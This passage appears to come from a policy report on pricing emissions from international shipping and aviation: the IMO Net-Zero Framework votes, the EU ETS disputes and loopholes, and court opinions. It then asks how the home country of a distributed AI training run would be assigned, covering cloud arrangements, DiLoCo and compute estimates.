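Burning the fuel releases 31,500 tonnes of CO2. The other 6,000 tonnes come mainly from producing it.

Ship & Bunker's *Net-Zero Framework Faces Risk of Being Watered Down* (2026) gives an average price of $833.50 a tonne for very low sulphur fuel oil in 20 ports. At that price, this ship's fuel would cost about $8.3 million a year, and the charge would add 13% to that. In 2030 the ship would exceed the base target by 8%, so it would pay $1.63 million, or 20% of its fuel bill. The approved text sets no price for 2035, but at the 2028 prices the charge would be about $4.8 million.

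The ship pays for only 17% of its emissions in 2028, so the charge averages $28 per tonne across all its emissions. An owner who sails more slowly to save fuel therefore saves $28 for each tonne of emissions avoided, plus the cost of the fuel, while one who switches to a cleaner fuel saves $380 per tonne until the ship reaches the base target. The framework encourages cleaner fuel much more strongly than lower fuel use.

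Suppose a similar ship runs entirely on a fuel with an intensity of 15 grams per MJ. That is 62.4 grams per MJ below the direct compliance target, so the ship earns about 25,100 credits, enough to cover the emissions above the base target from nearly 17 ships like the first. Buyers would pay up to $380 per credit, so the credits could be worth as much as $9.5 million, more than the first ship's total fuel bill.

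#### No country to charge

The framework charges the ship and pays the money into an international fund. This avoids the problem SBSTA never solved, because no emissions have to be assigned to any country's national total. The charge is the same whatever flag the ship flies. The flag state checks the ship's yearly report and issues a statement of compliance. If the owner changes flag mid-year, the ship reports the first part of the year to the old flag state, so reflagging doesn't erase the debt.

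The framework's only exemption based on location is for ships that stay entirely within their own flag state's waters. The container ship's domestic leg from Rotterdam to Amsterdam would therefore count both under the framework and in the Dutch total.

Like the efficiency rules, the framework limits a ratio, not total emissions. If the average fuel intensity fell by 30% and ships used 20% more energy, emissions would fall by only 16%. Shipping researchers at UCL (2025) expected the framework and the existing efficiency rules together to reduce emissions by about 10% from their 2008 level by 2030, half the minimum reduction in the IMO's strategy.

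### The vote to adjourn

The IMO usually decides by consensus, but the committee approved the framework in April 2025 by roll-call vote, according to the IMO's *Report of the Marine Environment Protection Committee on its eighty third session*. The committee was due to vote on adoption at an extraordinary session in London that October.

Before the session, the United States threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that supported the proposed charge on shipping emissions, according to ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026). On the last day, 17 October, Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the session for a year, citing the division over carbon pricing. Brazil objected that the delay amounted to rejecting the framework, because all its dates would need revising.

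The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions, according to Lloyd's List's *IMO to delay Net-Zero Framework vote for one year*. China, Russia and the large oil exporters supported the delay. EU countries opposed it, except Greece and Cyprus, which have large shipping industries and abstained. Pacific island delegates walked out in protest.

A motion to adjourn needs only a simple majority, so four countries changing sides would have defeated it. The vote count doesn't show whether the American threats changed that many votes. Singapore, for instance, said the IMO needed more time to consider the framework.

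Adoption would have been harder to win. The 49 countries that opposed the delay were 46% of those voting, well short of the two thirds needed for adoption. But the two votes are not directly comparable. Some countries that wanted a delay may still have backed the framework. Annex VI also has fewer than 127 parties, so some of the 127 countries that voted or abstained on the delay would have had no vote on adoption.

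### From April to December 2026

Nearly 100 delegations spoke about the framework when the committee met again in April 2026, according to the IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee "back on track" towards consensus* (2026). The committee set up a working group and let governments propose changes to the draft they had already approved. It also set aside 4 December to resume the extraordinary session, according to the IMO's *MEPC 84th session* (2026).

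The draft remained largely intact after the working group's first meeting in September, although the United States and several oil-producing countries wanted to weaken it (Schuler, 2026, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*). The second meeting ended on 27 November without an agreed text. Most of the countries that spoke still supported the two targets, the central fund and payments for clean fuel, according to UCL researchers cited in Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026). A minority, mainly oil producers, wanted a single target.

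Some opponents also objected on legal grounds. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reports that several delegations considered any compulsory payment outside the scope of Annex VI, which deals with air pollution from ships. If that view prevailed, governments would need a different legal basis for the price, even if they changed its level.

When the committee opened its session on 30 November, it extended the meeting to 4 December, the day reserved for the vote, but it never resumed the extraordinary session. Arsenio Dominguez, the IMO's secretary-general, said that governments wanted a compromise and that forcing a decision could complicate the later work on guidelines and verification. His reasoning has some merit, since flag states that opposed the rules would have to check ships' reports under them. But waiting for consensus gives a minority more influence than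 it would have in a vote.

The governments left London with an outline for a new text, written by the chair of the working group. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes its main changes:

- A single target curve replaces the two targets at first and later splits into two.
- A company whose ship misses its target can invest in projects to reduce shipping emissions instead of paying into the fund.
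- The rules enter into force in 2029, and ships have to comply from 2030.

The outline doesn't give the new targets or the date of the split, which could greatly change the example ship's charge. If the single target were 4% below the 2008 average and the price were $380, the ship would pay $570,000 in the first year. If the target were 17% below and the price were $100, it would pay $638,000, but switching to a cleaner fuel would save only $100 per tonne. Both charges are well below the $1.06 million in the approved framework. The delay alone would spare the ship about $2.4 million in charges for 2028 and 2029.

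The 2029 date leaves little room for another postponement. If the committee approves a text in April 2027 and follows the 2025 timetable, with about six months to adoption and another 16 to entry into force, the rules will take effect around February or March 2029. Schuler (2026) reports in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* that the April 2025 draft has not formally lapsed, but Dominguez said the April talks would focus on the new text.

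### What the governments and shipowners want

The United States opposes any compulsory price on emissions. In October 2025 its secretaries of state, energy and transportation called the framework a global carbon tax and argued that it would raise costs for American consumers. The United States has proposed a voluntary scheme that would reward ships for reducing emissions. Without revenue from a charge, the rewards would need another source of funding.

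Saudi Arabia also opposes a compulsory price. It and Iraq are among the countries that proposed the investment option in the new outline. The owner of the example ship would pay $1.06 million under the approved framework and not get it back, but under the investment option could put the same sum into a fuel plant and keep the profits. If the plant earned 8% a year and the owner could have earned 10% elsewhere, missing the target would cost only about $21,000 a year in lost income.

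The case for direct investment is that the money would go to shipping projects without passing through a new international fund. UCL researchers saw support for the idea spread beyond the oil producers in November. But a delegate told Carbon Brief that companies expecting a return would choose the most profitable projects, leaving small island states until last. The EU, Britain, Kenya and Pacific countries also worried that direct investment would weaken the incentive to cut emissions.

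The EU and several Pacific island countries want to keep a compulsory charge, partly to fund help for the countries most exposed to climate change. The EU already charges ships for emissions on voyages to and from its ports, so its shipping companies would lose less from a global price than companies that pay nothing today.

The approved framework was already a compromise for the island states, which had asked for a flat levy on all shipping emissions. At $100 a tonne, such a levy would cost the example ship $3.75 million in 2028, three and a half times the framework's charge. Tonga feared that the new outline would only postpone the main disputes to the next session. Simon Kofe, a minister of Tuvalu, said his country might take the matter to the International Court of Justice.

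The International Chamber of Shipping (ICS), the shipowners' association, supports a global price. In July 2025, its *Support for adoption of IMO Net Zero Framework* (2025) urged governments to adopt the framework and stressed the importance of rewarding clean fuels. After the December session, ICS secretary-general Thomas Kazakos said he was disappointed but saw "real progress". Ship & Bunker's *ICS Expresses Disappointment Over Lack of Deal on Net-Zero Framework* (2026) reports that he wants a single set of rules because owners and fuel producers need certainty before they invest billions of dollars, and because ships should not pay several governments for the same emissions.

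An owner choosing a ship today has to guess which rules will apply to it in the 2040s. A vessel that can run on methanol or ammonia costs more to build, and it pays off only if a charge or a reward closes the price gap between clean and ordinary fuel. Tristan Smith of UCL leads the greenhouse gas delegation of the Institute of Marine Engineering, Science and Technology at the IMO. In comments published by the institute, he said companies should now prepare for a mixture of IMO, regional and national regulation, rather than IMO rules alone.

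## What happened when governments acted on their own?

The EU has twice put a price on emissions from international journeys without waiting for ICAO or the IMO. In 2012 it extended its Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) to all flights to and from Europe, but within a year it narrowed this to flights inside Europe. Since 2024 it has charged ships for half of their emissions on voyages to and from its ports. Britain, by contrast, will count international aviation and shipping in its carbon budget from 2033.

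### The airlines' case against the EU

From January 2012, EU law required airlines of any nationality to surrender one permit for each tonne of CO2 emitted by flights that took off from or landed at an EU airport. For example, a flight from New York to Paris that burned 50 tonnes of fuel would emit 158 tonnes of CO2. The airline would owe 158 permits, even though the aircraft burned nearly all of that fuel over North America and the Atlantic.

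American airlines and their trade association challenged the law in an English court, which referred the questions to the EU's court as case C-366/10. The airlines argued that the EU was regulating other countries' airspace and the high seas, and that the permits were a disguised fuel tax. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2011) rejected both arguments in December 2011.

On the first, the judges reasoned that an aircraft at an EU airport is on EU territory and fully subject to EU law. The EU can therefore make permits a condition of using the airport, and can base the number required on the whole flight. An aircraft that crosses Europe without landing needs no permits. The judges added that EU environmental law can apply to pollution that reaches EU territory even if its cause lies partly outside, as with oil spilled beyond territorial waters.

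On the second, they found no "direct and inseverable link" between the fuel an aircraft burned and what the airline paid. In 2012 airlines received most of their permits free. An airline with 130 free permits for the New York flight had to buy 28 more, while one with 160 could sell two at a profit. The distinction makes little economic difference, because for each extra tonne of CO2 an airline must either buy a permit or give up the chance to sell one. The EU has since ended general free allocation to airlines, which also weakens this part of the reasoning, though the permit price, unlike a tax rate, still varies with the market.

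The airlines also relied on Article 2.2 of the Kyoto Protocol, which told industrialised countries to work through ICAO. The judges held that the article was too imprecise for an airline to rely on in court. The same imprecision had let governments do little about these emissions.

The judges did not decide whether the law complied with the Chicago Convention, the treaty that established ICAO, because the EU is not a party to it. All the EU's member countries are parties, so other governments could still accuse them of breaking the treaty.

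### Retaliation and retreat

In February 2012 China barred its airlines from taking part in the scheme without government approval, according to DW's *Chinese refusal* (2012). China estimated that the scheme would cost its airlines 800 million yuan ($125 million) a year. Later that month opponents of the scheme, including China, Russia, India and the United States, met in Moscow and agreed on a list of retaliatory measures, DW reported.

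Airbus was an easy target. In March an Airbus spokesman said China was refusing to approve orders for 35 A330s and that another ten orders, for A380s, were under threat, according to the Associated Press' *Airbus Says China Blocking Orders Over EU Scheme* (2012). Their combined list price was at least $12 billion, nearly a hundred times the yearly cost that China objected to.

The U.S. Congress' *European Union Emissions Trading Scheme Prohibition Act of 2011* became law on 27 November 2012. Under the act, the Secretary of Transportation must bar American airlines from the EU scheme if the secretary finds that a ban is in the public interest, and American officials should negotiate a worldwide approach to aircraft emissions. Tom Petri, who chaired the House aviation subcommittee, called ICAO "the correct forum" in the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Law Prohibits Unfair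 EU Taxation of U.S. Aviation*.

The EU had backed down earlier that month. Its "stop the clock" decision limited the scheme to flights within the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The EU presented this as a way to support talks in ICAO, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *European Commission Proposes to Extend EU ETS to International Flights Beyond Europe*. The limit was meant to last a year, but lawmakers kept extending it.

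The EU may have overestimated the danger. A 2012 column on VoxEU, an economic policy website, argued that the trade threats were unlikely to be credible. The Airbus orders were worth several billion euros, while the EU imported €292 billion of goods from China in 2011 and could have retaliated. In August 2012, more than two months before the retreat, a Chinese leasing company ordered 50 Airbus A320s during a visit by the German chancellor, Angela Merkel. It was the first Chinese order since the dispute began, according to Australian Aviation's *Chinese Airbus deal signals shift in EU carbon tax row* (2012). China may have been giving up the boycott, or it may already have expected the EU to yield.

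### The proposal of July 2026

On 17 July 2026, the European Commission proposed to charge for some flights out of Europe from 2029, after finding that CORSIA did not meet its criteria. The scheme would cover flights from the EEA to destinations within 5,000 km of the largest airport in the EU's geographical centre, according to the Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026). *EU ETS Phase V* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, identifies that airport as Frankfurt.

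The limit is measured from Frankfurt, so the length of the flight doesn't matter. The distances below are approximate straight-line distances over the earth's surface.

| Flight | Length of flight | Destination's distance from Frankfurt | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris to Dubai | 5,200 km | 4,800 km | Yes |
| Lisbon to Dubai | 6,100 km | 4,800 km | Yes |
| Dublin to Boston | 4,800 km | 5,900 km | No |
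| Paris to New York | 5,800 km | 6,200 km | No |
| Dubai to Paris | 5,200 km | – | No, arrivals are exempt |

Destinations in the United States, China, India and Brazil all fall outside the limit. Business jet operators would pay for flights in both directions, whatever the distance.

The Commission values 400 million permits at about €30 billion, or €75 each. A flight from Paris to Dubai that burns 60 tonnes of fuel emits 189 tonnes of CO2, so its permits would cost about €14,200. The airline could deduct what it pays under CORSIA for the same emissions. With a growth factor of 0.15 and an illustrative credit price of €20, the deduction would be about €570, or 4% of the permit cost.

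The limit could also distort competition on longer journeys. If a passenger flies from Paris to Singapore via Dubai, the flight to Dubai needs permits, but a nonstop flight to Singapore needs none. Airlines with hubs in Dubai or Istanbul would therefore pay a charge that their nonstop competitors avoid.

Transport & Environment's *EU takes half-hearted step towards taxing international flights* estimates that 47% of European aviation emissions would stay exempt. The group also estimates that the EU would forgo about €4.2 billion in revenue by leaving out the other departing flights. It campaigns for full coverage, but the 47% figure is plausible because long flights burn much more fuel than short ones.

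#### Objections from both sides

ICAO objects that a second scheme could charge airlines twice and fragment the global effort. Double charging would be a small problem at the prices assumed above, even without the deduction, because CORSIA costs so little. Fragmentation is a more serious concern, because governments that resent the EU's charge could stop cooperating on CORSIA.

GreenAir News reports that airlines object for different reasons. IATA opposes any EU pricing of emissions beyond its borders and calls the approach discredited. Airlines for Europe, which represents European carriers, wants all the money passengers pay through the ETS to be spent on cutting aviation's emissions. The Association of Asia Pacific Airlines welcomed the exemption for long flights but fears that other regions will set up similar schemes. The U.S. Department of Transportation said it was "deeply concerned"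 and would take steps to protect American consumers and businesses if needed, although the proposal exempts every flight to the United States.

Environmental groups complain about the exemptions. Opportunity Green, a campaign group, points out that the Commission included North Africa, which has relatively little traffic with Europe, and left out the United States and China, which the group sees as giving in to bullies. Lecca (2026), in *UN rejects EU carbon pricing for flights to Middle East*, reports that the Commission met opposition to covering all departing flights, which a senior EU official said had been "one of the options". The United States and China were among the countries that threatened retaliation in 2012, but the limit also fits the Commission's stated aim of giving CORSIA more time.

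If the Commission finds CORSIA successful when it reassesses the scheme in 2032, the ETS will go back to covering flights within the EEA and to a few close partners such as Britain and Switzerland. If not, the Commission may propose to cover all departing flights.

The European Parliament and the member countries aim to agree on the proposal by early 2027, and the Commission would give countries until 31 December 2028 to write it into national law, according to Clyde & Co's *EU-ETS* (2026). The current exemption for flights beyond Europe expires on 31 December 2026, so lawmakers have to settle what applies in 2027 and 2028. Airlines do not have to surrender permits for 2027 until September 2028, which leaves time to set the rules for that year retroactively.

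### Charging ships for half a voyage

The EU has kept its rules on shipping emissions in place. Since January 2024, the ETS has covered ships of 5,000 gross tonnage and above that carry cargo or passengers to, from or between EU ports. Shipping companies must hand over permits for all emissions in EU ports and on voyages between them, and for half of the emissions on voyages between an EU port and a port elsewhere. The EU phased in this requirement, which applied to 40% of these emissions for 2024, 70% for 2025 and all of them from 2026.

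This is the departure-or-destination rule from SBSTA's 1996 shortlist, with half of a voyage's emissions assigned to each end. The table applies it to the container ship that sails from Singapore to Rotterdam, Amsterdam and Hamburg. The fuel quantities are illustrative, and emissions in port are left out.

| Leg | Fuel burned, tonnes | CO2, tonnes | Share charged | Permits owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
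| Singapore to Rotterdam | 2,000 | 6,300 | 50% | 3,150 |
| Rotterdam to Amsterdam | 10 | 32 | 100% | 32 |
| Amsterdam to Hamburg | 50 | 158 | 100% | 158 |
| Total | 2,060 | 6,490 | 51% | 3,340 |

At €75 per permit, the company pays about €250,000, whether the ship flies the flag of Panama or Germany and whether it refuelled in Singapore or Rotterdam. If Singapore adopted the same rule, it would charge for the other half of the first leg, and the two governments together would charge for each tonne exactly once.

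Under the ETS, as under CORSIA, the route determines which emissions count, and one government administers each company. A Greek company reports to Greece, while a company from outside the EU usually reports to the member country where its ships have called most often.

If the IMO adopts a global price, the Commission must report within 18 months on how the two schemes interact. It has proposed letting shipping companies surrender fewer permits in that case, so that they don't pay twice.

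### Avoidance through nearby ports

A stop just outside the EU could remove most of the charge. Suppose the ship from Singapore stops at Tangier in Morocco on its way to Rotterdam, after burning 1,700 of its 2,000 tonnes of fuel. If the stop counted, the voyage into the EU would begin at Tangier. The company would owe permits for half the emissions from the last 300 tonnes, or about 470 permits instead of 3,150, and would save roughly €200,000.

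EU law therefore ignores container ships' stops at certain nearby transhipment ports, which mainly move containers from one ship to another. A port qualifies if it lies within 300 nautical miles of an EU port and transhipment makes up more than 65% of its container traffic. The Commission's first list named Tangier and Egypt's East Port Said. Because the stop at Tangier is ignored, the voyage still counts as starting in Singapore, and the company owes all 3,150 permits.

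The rule doesn't work if the large ship doesn't continue to the EU. The ship can unload at Tangier and return to Asia, while a smaller ship carries the containers to Rotterdam. The large ship then owes nothing for the long crossing, and an EU port loses the transhipment business.

The European Commission's 2026 proposal would lower the 65% threshold to 50% and add suitable container ports within 150 nautical miles of an EU port. It would make exceptions for countries with equivalent carbon measures and review the list every year instead of every two years. It would also temporarily reduce the charge for large container ships that call at EU ports on long voyages, to make avoidance less worthwhile. Transport & Environment warns that this discount would create another loophole.

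The recitals in the proposal describe avoidance as a risk and cite no measured loss of emissions or traffic. Measuring avoidance is difficult because attacks in the Red Sea pushed many container ships onto the route around Africa just as the charge began. That route passes close to Tangier, so growth in the port's traffic could be due to the diversion rather than the ETS.

### Counting the emissions at home

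Britain sets a legal limit, called a carbon budget, on its emissions for each five-year period. The sixth budget, which Parliament approved in 2021, allows 965 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent from 2033 to 2037. It is the first to include Britain's share of international aviation and shipping. Earlier budgets left room for these emissions without counting them.

The government estimates its share mainly from fuel sold in Britain, as it does for the memo item. From 2033, a fall in fuel sales for international journeys will therefore help it meet its budget. But the British figure also falls when a ship refuels in Rotterdam instead of Southampton, so the weakness of a rule based on fuel sales remains.

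No international body had to approve the change, and it binds nobody outside Britain. It doesn't alter Britain's reports to the UNFCCC, where the emissions remain a memo item, or its pledge under the Paris Agreement. That pledge is to cut emissions to 81% below 1990 levels by 2035, excluding the two sectors. The sixth budget, which includes them, implies a cut of about 78% by the same year.

Few other governments have gone as far. French law requires the national low-carbon strategy to set an indicative ceiling for emissions from international transport to and from France. The EU's pledge under the Paris Agreement includes the flights that already need ETS permits, such as those within the EEA and from the EEA to Britain. The Commission's 2026 proposal would require permits for more flights, but the Commission does not yet want to include them in that pledge or in the EU's legal climate targets.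 An airline would then pay for its emissions on a flight from Paris to Dubai, but those emissions would not count towards any target. If Britain keeps its present trading system, it will count the emissions of a flight from London to New York towards its targets without requiring permits for them.

### What the courts said about governments' duties

Two international courts have since issued advisory opinions on governments' climate duties. The opinions are not binding, but national judges and negotiators cite them as statements of existing law.

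On 21 May 2024, at the request of a group of small island states, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that greenhouse gas emissions are pollution of the marine environment under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Parties must therefore take all necessary measures to prevent, reduce and control them, and the judges did not accept that complying with the Paris Agreement is enough by itself. The convention gives flag states specific duties over their ships, and its article on pollution through the air also covers aircraft on a country's register.

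The International Court of Justice gave a broader opinion on 23 July 2025, answering a question from the UN General Assembly. It advised that every country must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate. This duty comes from customary law as well as the climate treaties, so it applies even to countries that have left the treaties. A country that breaches it can be legally responsible for the damage.

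Neither court set a rule for assigning bunker emissions to countries or said how much any country must cut. The opinions do make it harder for a government to argue that its responsibility ended when it sent the problem to ICAO and the IMO. Panama, for example, has duties for the Greek-owned bulk carrier on its register whether or not the IMO agrees on a price on emissions. But these duties require a serious effort, and Panama could cite its enforcement of the IMO's existing efficiency rules as evidence of one. Both courts also stressed the duty to cooperate, which ICAO and its supporters can cite against a government that acts alone.

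### Did acting alone help or hurt the global effort?

One view is that unilateral measures divide the global effort. The reaction to the EU's law in 2012 supports this view. China banned its airlines from taking part, the United States passed a law against taking part, and opposing governments drew up a list of retaliatory measures. Airlines and shipowners also face overlapping rules, and governments that object to the EU's methods have a reason to resist its proposals in the UN agencies.

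The other view is that the agencies moved because the EU threatened to act without them. Annie Petsonk, a lawyer quoted in the Environmental Defense Fund's *Disappointing, short-sighted Senate bill could jeopardize international action on aviation pollution*, called the ETS "the one lever that actually moved ICAO" after 15 years of inaction. Her group campaigned for the scheme, but the dates support her. ICAO had no global market measure when the EU's law took effect in 2012. Its members agreed in 2013 to develop one and adopted CORSIA in 2016. Even the American law against the EU scheme directed officials to seek a worldwide alternative.

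The IMO also acted after the EU set deadlines. In 2009 the EU said it would prepare its own measure for shipping if there was no international agreement by the end of 2011, and the IMO adopted its first efficiency standard in July 2011. In March 2018 the EU passed a law under which either the IMO or the EU should act from 2023, and the IMO adopted its first climate strategy a month later. The 2018 case is weaker evidence of EU influence, because IMO members had already planned in 2016 to adopt a strategy in 2018. But coincidence is a less likely explanation for the whole pattern given Oberthür's earlier finding that the agencies acted largely for fear of regulation elsewhere.

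The record fits the second view better. The 2012 dispute did not prevent an agreement in ICAO. In April 2025, more than a year after the EU began charging ships, most of the governments that voted for or against a global price in the IMO supported it. The United States and Saudi Arabia then led the resistance to that price, but they objected to a compulsory global charge and would have opposed one even without a European scheme.

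However, the pressure did more to produce an agreement than to make its rules strict. Once the EU had suspended its charge on long flights, ICAO's members could satisfy the EU with a scheme that costs airlines, per tonne emitted, a small fraction of the price of an ETS permit. The 2026 proposal puts less pressure on the governments that matter most for CORSIA than the 2012 law did. Flights to China and the United States, neither of which has written CORSIA into national law, would stay exempt until at least the 2032 review.

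## When does an AI training run have no single home country?

The EU could charge foreign airlines and shipping companies because every flight uses an airport and every voyage uses a port. A training run has no such route. A developer sends data and instructions to a set of chips and gets back the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If the developer, its staff and the chips are all in one country, the run's home is clearly that country. Its home is less clear when the developer rents chips abroad or splits the run between countries, or when the chips are at sea, in orbit or in a building under foreign law.

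### The parties to a cloud run

A run on rented chips involves up to five parties or places:

- the developer, which designs the model and decides how to train it
- the cloud company, which operates the machines and rents them out
- the owner of the chips, which may be the cloud company or an investor behind it
- the host country, where the data centre stands
- the place from which the developer's staff direct the run

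One company can fill several of these roles. Google develops models, owns chips and runs data centres, but its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, is based in London, so a researcher there can start a run on chips in Iowa. In other cases, companies from several countries fill the roles. The table shows two arrangements from 2025.

| | Jakarta | Narvik (as planned) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | INF Tech, China | OpenAI, United States |
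| Cloud company | Indosat, Indonesia | Nscale, Britain |
| Owner of the chips | Indosat | Joint venture of Nscale and Aker, a Norwegian company |
| Host country | Indonesia | Norway |
| Place of direction | Probably China | Probably the United States |

The Wall Street Journal traced the Jakarta arrangement in November 2025. Aivres, a server maker in California, sold Indosat about 2,300 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, and Indosat rented them to INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai. Indosat's own nationality is debatable because Ooredoo of Qatar and CK Hutchison of Hong Kong jointly control it. As with the Greek-owned bulk carrier, the parties are spread across several countries.

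OpenAI, Nscale and Aker announced the Narvik project in July 2025, with a target of 100,000 NVIDIA chips by the end of 2026. Two months later Microsoft agreed to rent capacity from the same joint venture. Customers can change without the host country noticing anything at the site. The chips can also be used either to train models or to answer users' questions, so Norway could know how many are in Narvik without knowing how much training they do. A larger project in Abu Dhabi, announced in May 2025, has the same ambiguity. G42, an Emirati company, is to build a one-gigawatt data centre there for OpenAI and Oracle to operate.

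Sometimes a public body owns the computers used for a training run. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes training a model with about a trillion parameters on shared public computers in the EU. Some of Europe's largest public supercomputers, such as LUMI in Finland, belong to EuroHPC, an EU body based in Luxembourg. A company from a third member country can train on LUMI, which puts the developer, owner and host in three different countries.

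A third party may also pay for the run. In August 2026 an American project called Marin began training a model with 535 billion parameters on chips paid for by a foundation of NVIDIA's chief executive and his wife, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). The main parties are all American, so the gift doesn't change the run's home country. If the foundation and the developer were in different countries, a rule based on who pays would assign the run to a different country than a rule based on who develops the model.

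#### What each party knows

Only the developer is certain to know how much compute a run used. The cloud company knows how many chips it rented out and for how long, which gives an upper limit. Marin published enough about its run to show how far that limit is above the compute actually used. 虎嗅网's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reports a total of about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP (27 followed by 23 zeros) over roughly three months, on 11 racks of 72 chips each.

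Each of those chips can perform at most about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. The calculation for someone who knew only the rental contract would be:

792 chips × 90 days × 86,400 seconds × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ = 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is almost six times the real figure, because chips spend much of the time waiting for data or running below peak speed. Estimates of shipping emissions based on fuel sales differ much less from those based on ship movements. A cloud company could narrow the range by measuring how busy the chips are. The host government, which may see only a building and its electricity bill, knows less than either company.

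### Why a run normally stays in one place

Developers train large models on thousands of chips at once. In the usual method, called data parallelism, they put a copy of the model on each of many groups of chips. Each copy processes a different batch of the training data and calculates how every parameter should change. The copies then exchange these changes, called gradients, apply the average and move on to the next batch, so they stay identical.

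Training needs fast links because this exchange takes place after every batch and involves at least one number for every parameter. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives the example of training a model with 671 billion parameters over home internet connections with an upload speed of 60 megabits per second. One exchange would take about eight days, and the run needs about 235,000 exchanges, so it would last about 5,000 years.

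Data centres avoid the problem with short, very fast connections, which dedicated fibre can extend over long distances. NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart, with roughly 1,500 chips in each, and kept over 96% of the speed it had measured at a single site. Paris and Berlin are closer together than those two sites. Crossing an international border would complicate such a link legally but not technically.

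### Exchanging updates less often

A family of methods called DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication") makes slower links usable. Each site works alone for many steps before it exchanges anything:

1. All sites start with the same parameters.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data for a set number of steps, sometimes as many as 500.
3. Each site calculates how far its parameters have moved from the common starting point.
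4. The sites average these movements and use the result to update the shared model.
5. Every site takes the updated model and starts again.

Suppose a parameter starts at 2.00, and after 500 steps one site has moved it to 1.90 and another to 1.96. The sites lowered it by 0.10 and 0.04, an average of 0.07, so in the simplest version the shared value becomes 1.93. DiLoCo also carries over part of the direction of earlier updates, which gave better results in practice.

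Exchanging data only once every 500 steps cuts traffic by a factor of 500, which would reduce the 5,000 years in Epoch AI's example to ten. Sending each number in 4 bits instead of 32 would reduce that to a little over a year. Developers can also send only the largest changes and save the rest for later rounds.

The savings make training less efficient, because the copies drift apart between exchanges. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the compute, so the developer needs 1.5 times as much for the same result. If every further eightfold increase multiplied the compute needed by another 1.5, a run on 10,000 sites would need about six times the FLOP of a run at one site. That extrapolation goes far beyond anything developers have tested, but it suggests that a cap on FLOP would be somewhat stricter for a widely split run, because the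 same allowance would produce a weaker model.

More recent results are better. In late 2025, Acker, Becker and colleagues noted in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* that researchers had mostly compared how well such models predict text, and had little evidence on how they perform at tasks after further training. In April 2026, Google published Decoupled DiLoCo, a version in which sites don't wait for each other. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) tested it with eight groups of chips in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. They found that models of up to 9 billion parameters performed about as well as conventionally trained ones on text and image benchmarks. Losing a third of the compute often changes benchmark scores only slightly, so these results don't necessarily contradict the earlier estimate.

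Google also used the method outside a simulation to train a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second (Douillard, 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo*). Data centres can often get that much bandwidth from existing internet links. In Google's simulations, a run across eight data centres needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for conventional training.

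#### Sites that join and leave

Decoupled DiLoCo also lets a developer add spare chips partway through a run. In one experiment, Douillard, Rush and colleagues kept four groups of chips running throughout and at times added another twelve. The run performed half of its total FLOP while the extra groups were available and finished in 62% of the normal time.

If the twelve extra groups had been in a second country, that country would have hosted three quarters of the work in that half of the run, or 37.5% of the total, even though the groups were active for only about a fifth of the time. On most days, a government checking the data centre would have found no sign of the run. The developer could work out each country's share afterwards from its logs, but nobody could have known the shares before the run began.

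The computer that merges the updates adds another location. In Google's design, it holds the shared model but uses only ordinary processors and does little of the arithmetic. A rule that counted FLOP by location would attribute almost no compute to the country where the finished model first exists.

### How large are the split runs?

The training compute of a language model is roughly:

FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens

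Tokens are the word fragments in the training data. For each token, the chips need about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to calculate how to improve it. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. Marin uses 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters for each token and trained on 18.75 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × 23 billion × 18.75 trillion, or 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, close to the published figure.

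The table compares the largest pooled runs over the internet, in which independent participants contribute chips, with Marin's run in a single cluster.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Who contributed chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 machines at a time, on three continents |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants |
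| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | At least 70 participants, about 17 at a time |
| Marin (2026) | 23 billion active | 18.75 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | One cluster of 11 racks |

Covenant-72B is the largest completed pooled run in these sources. According to *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), each participant needed at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips. The participants trained for 20 minutes, spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging updates and started again, so the chips were computing about 94.5% of the time, compared with 82% for INTELLECT-1. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged updates only every 30 steps and compressed them by a factor of 146, which together cut the traffic more than 4,000-fold.

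The run was still slow. It began on 12 September 2025, according to Templar Research's *Checkpoint One*, and Covenant AI announced the finished model on 10 March 2026. The developers had to extend their schedule because fewer participants joined than planned. Marin's 11 racks were due to do more than five times as much work in about half the time.

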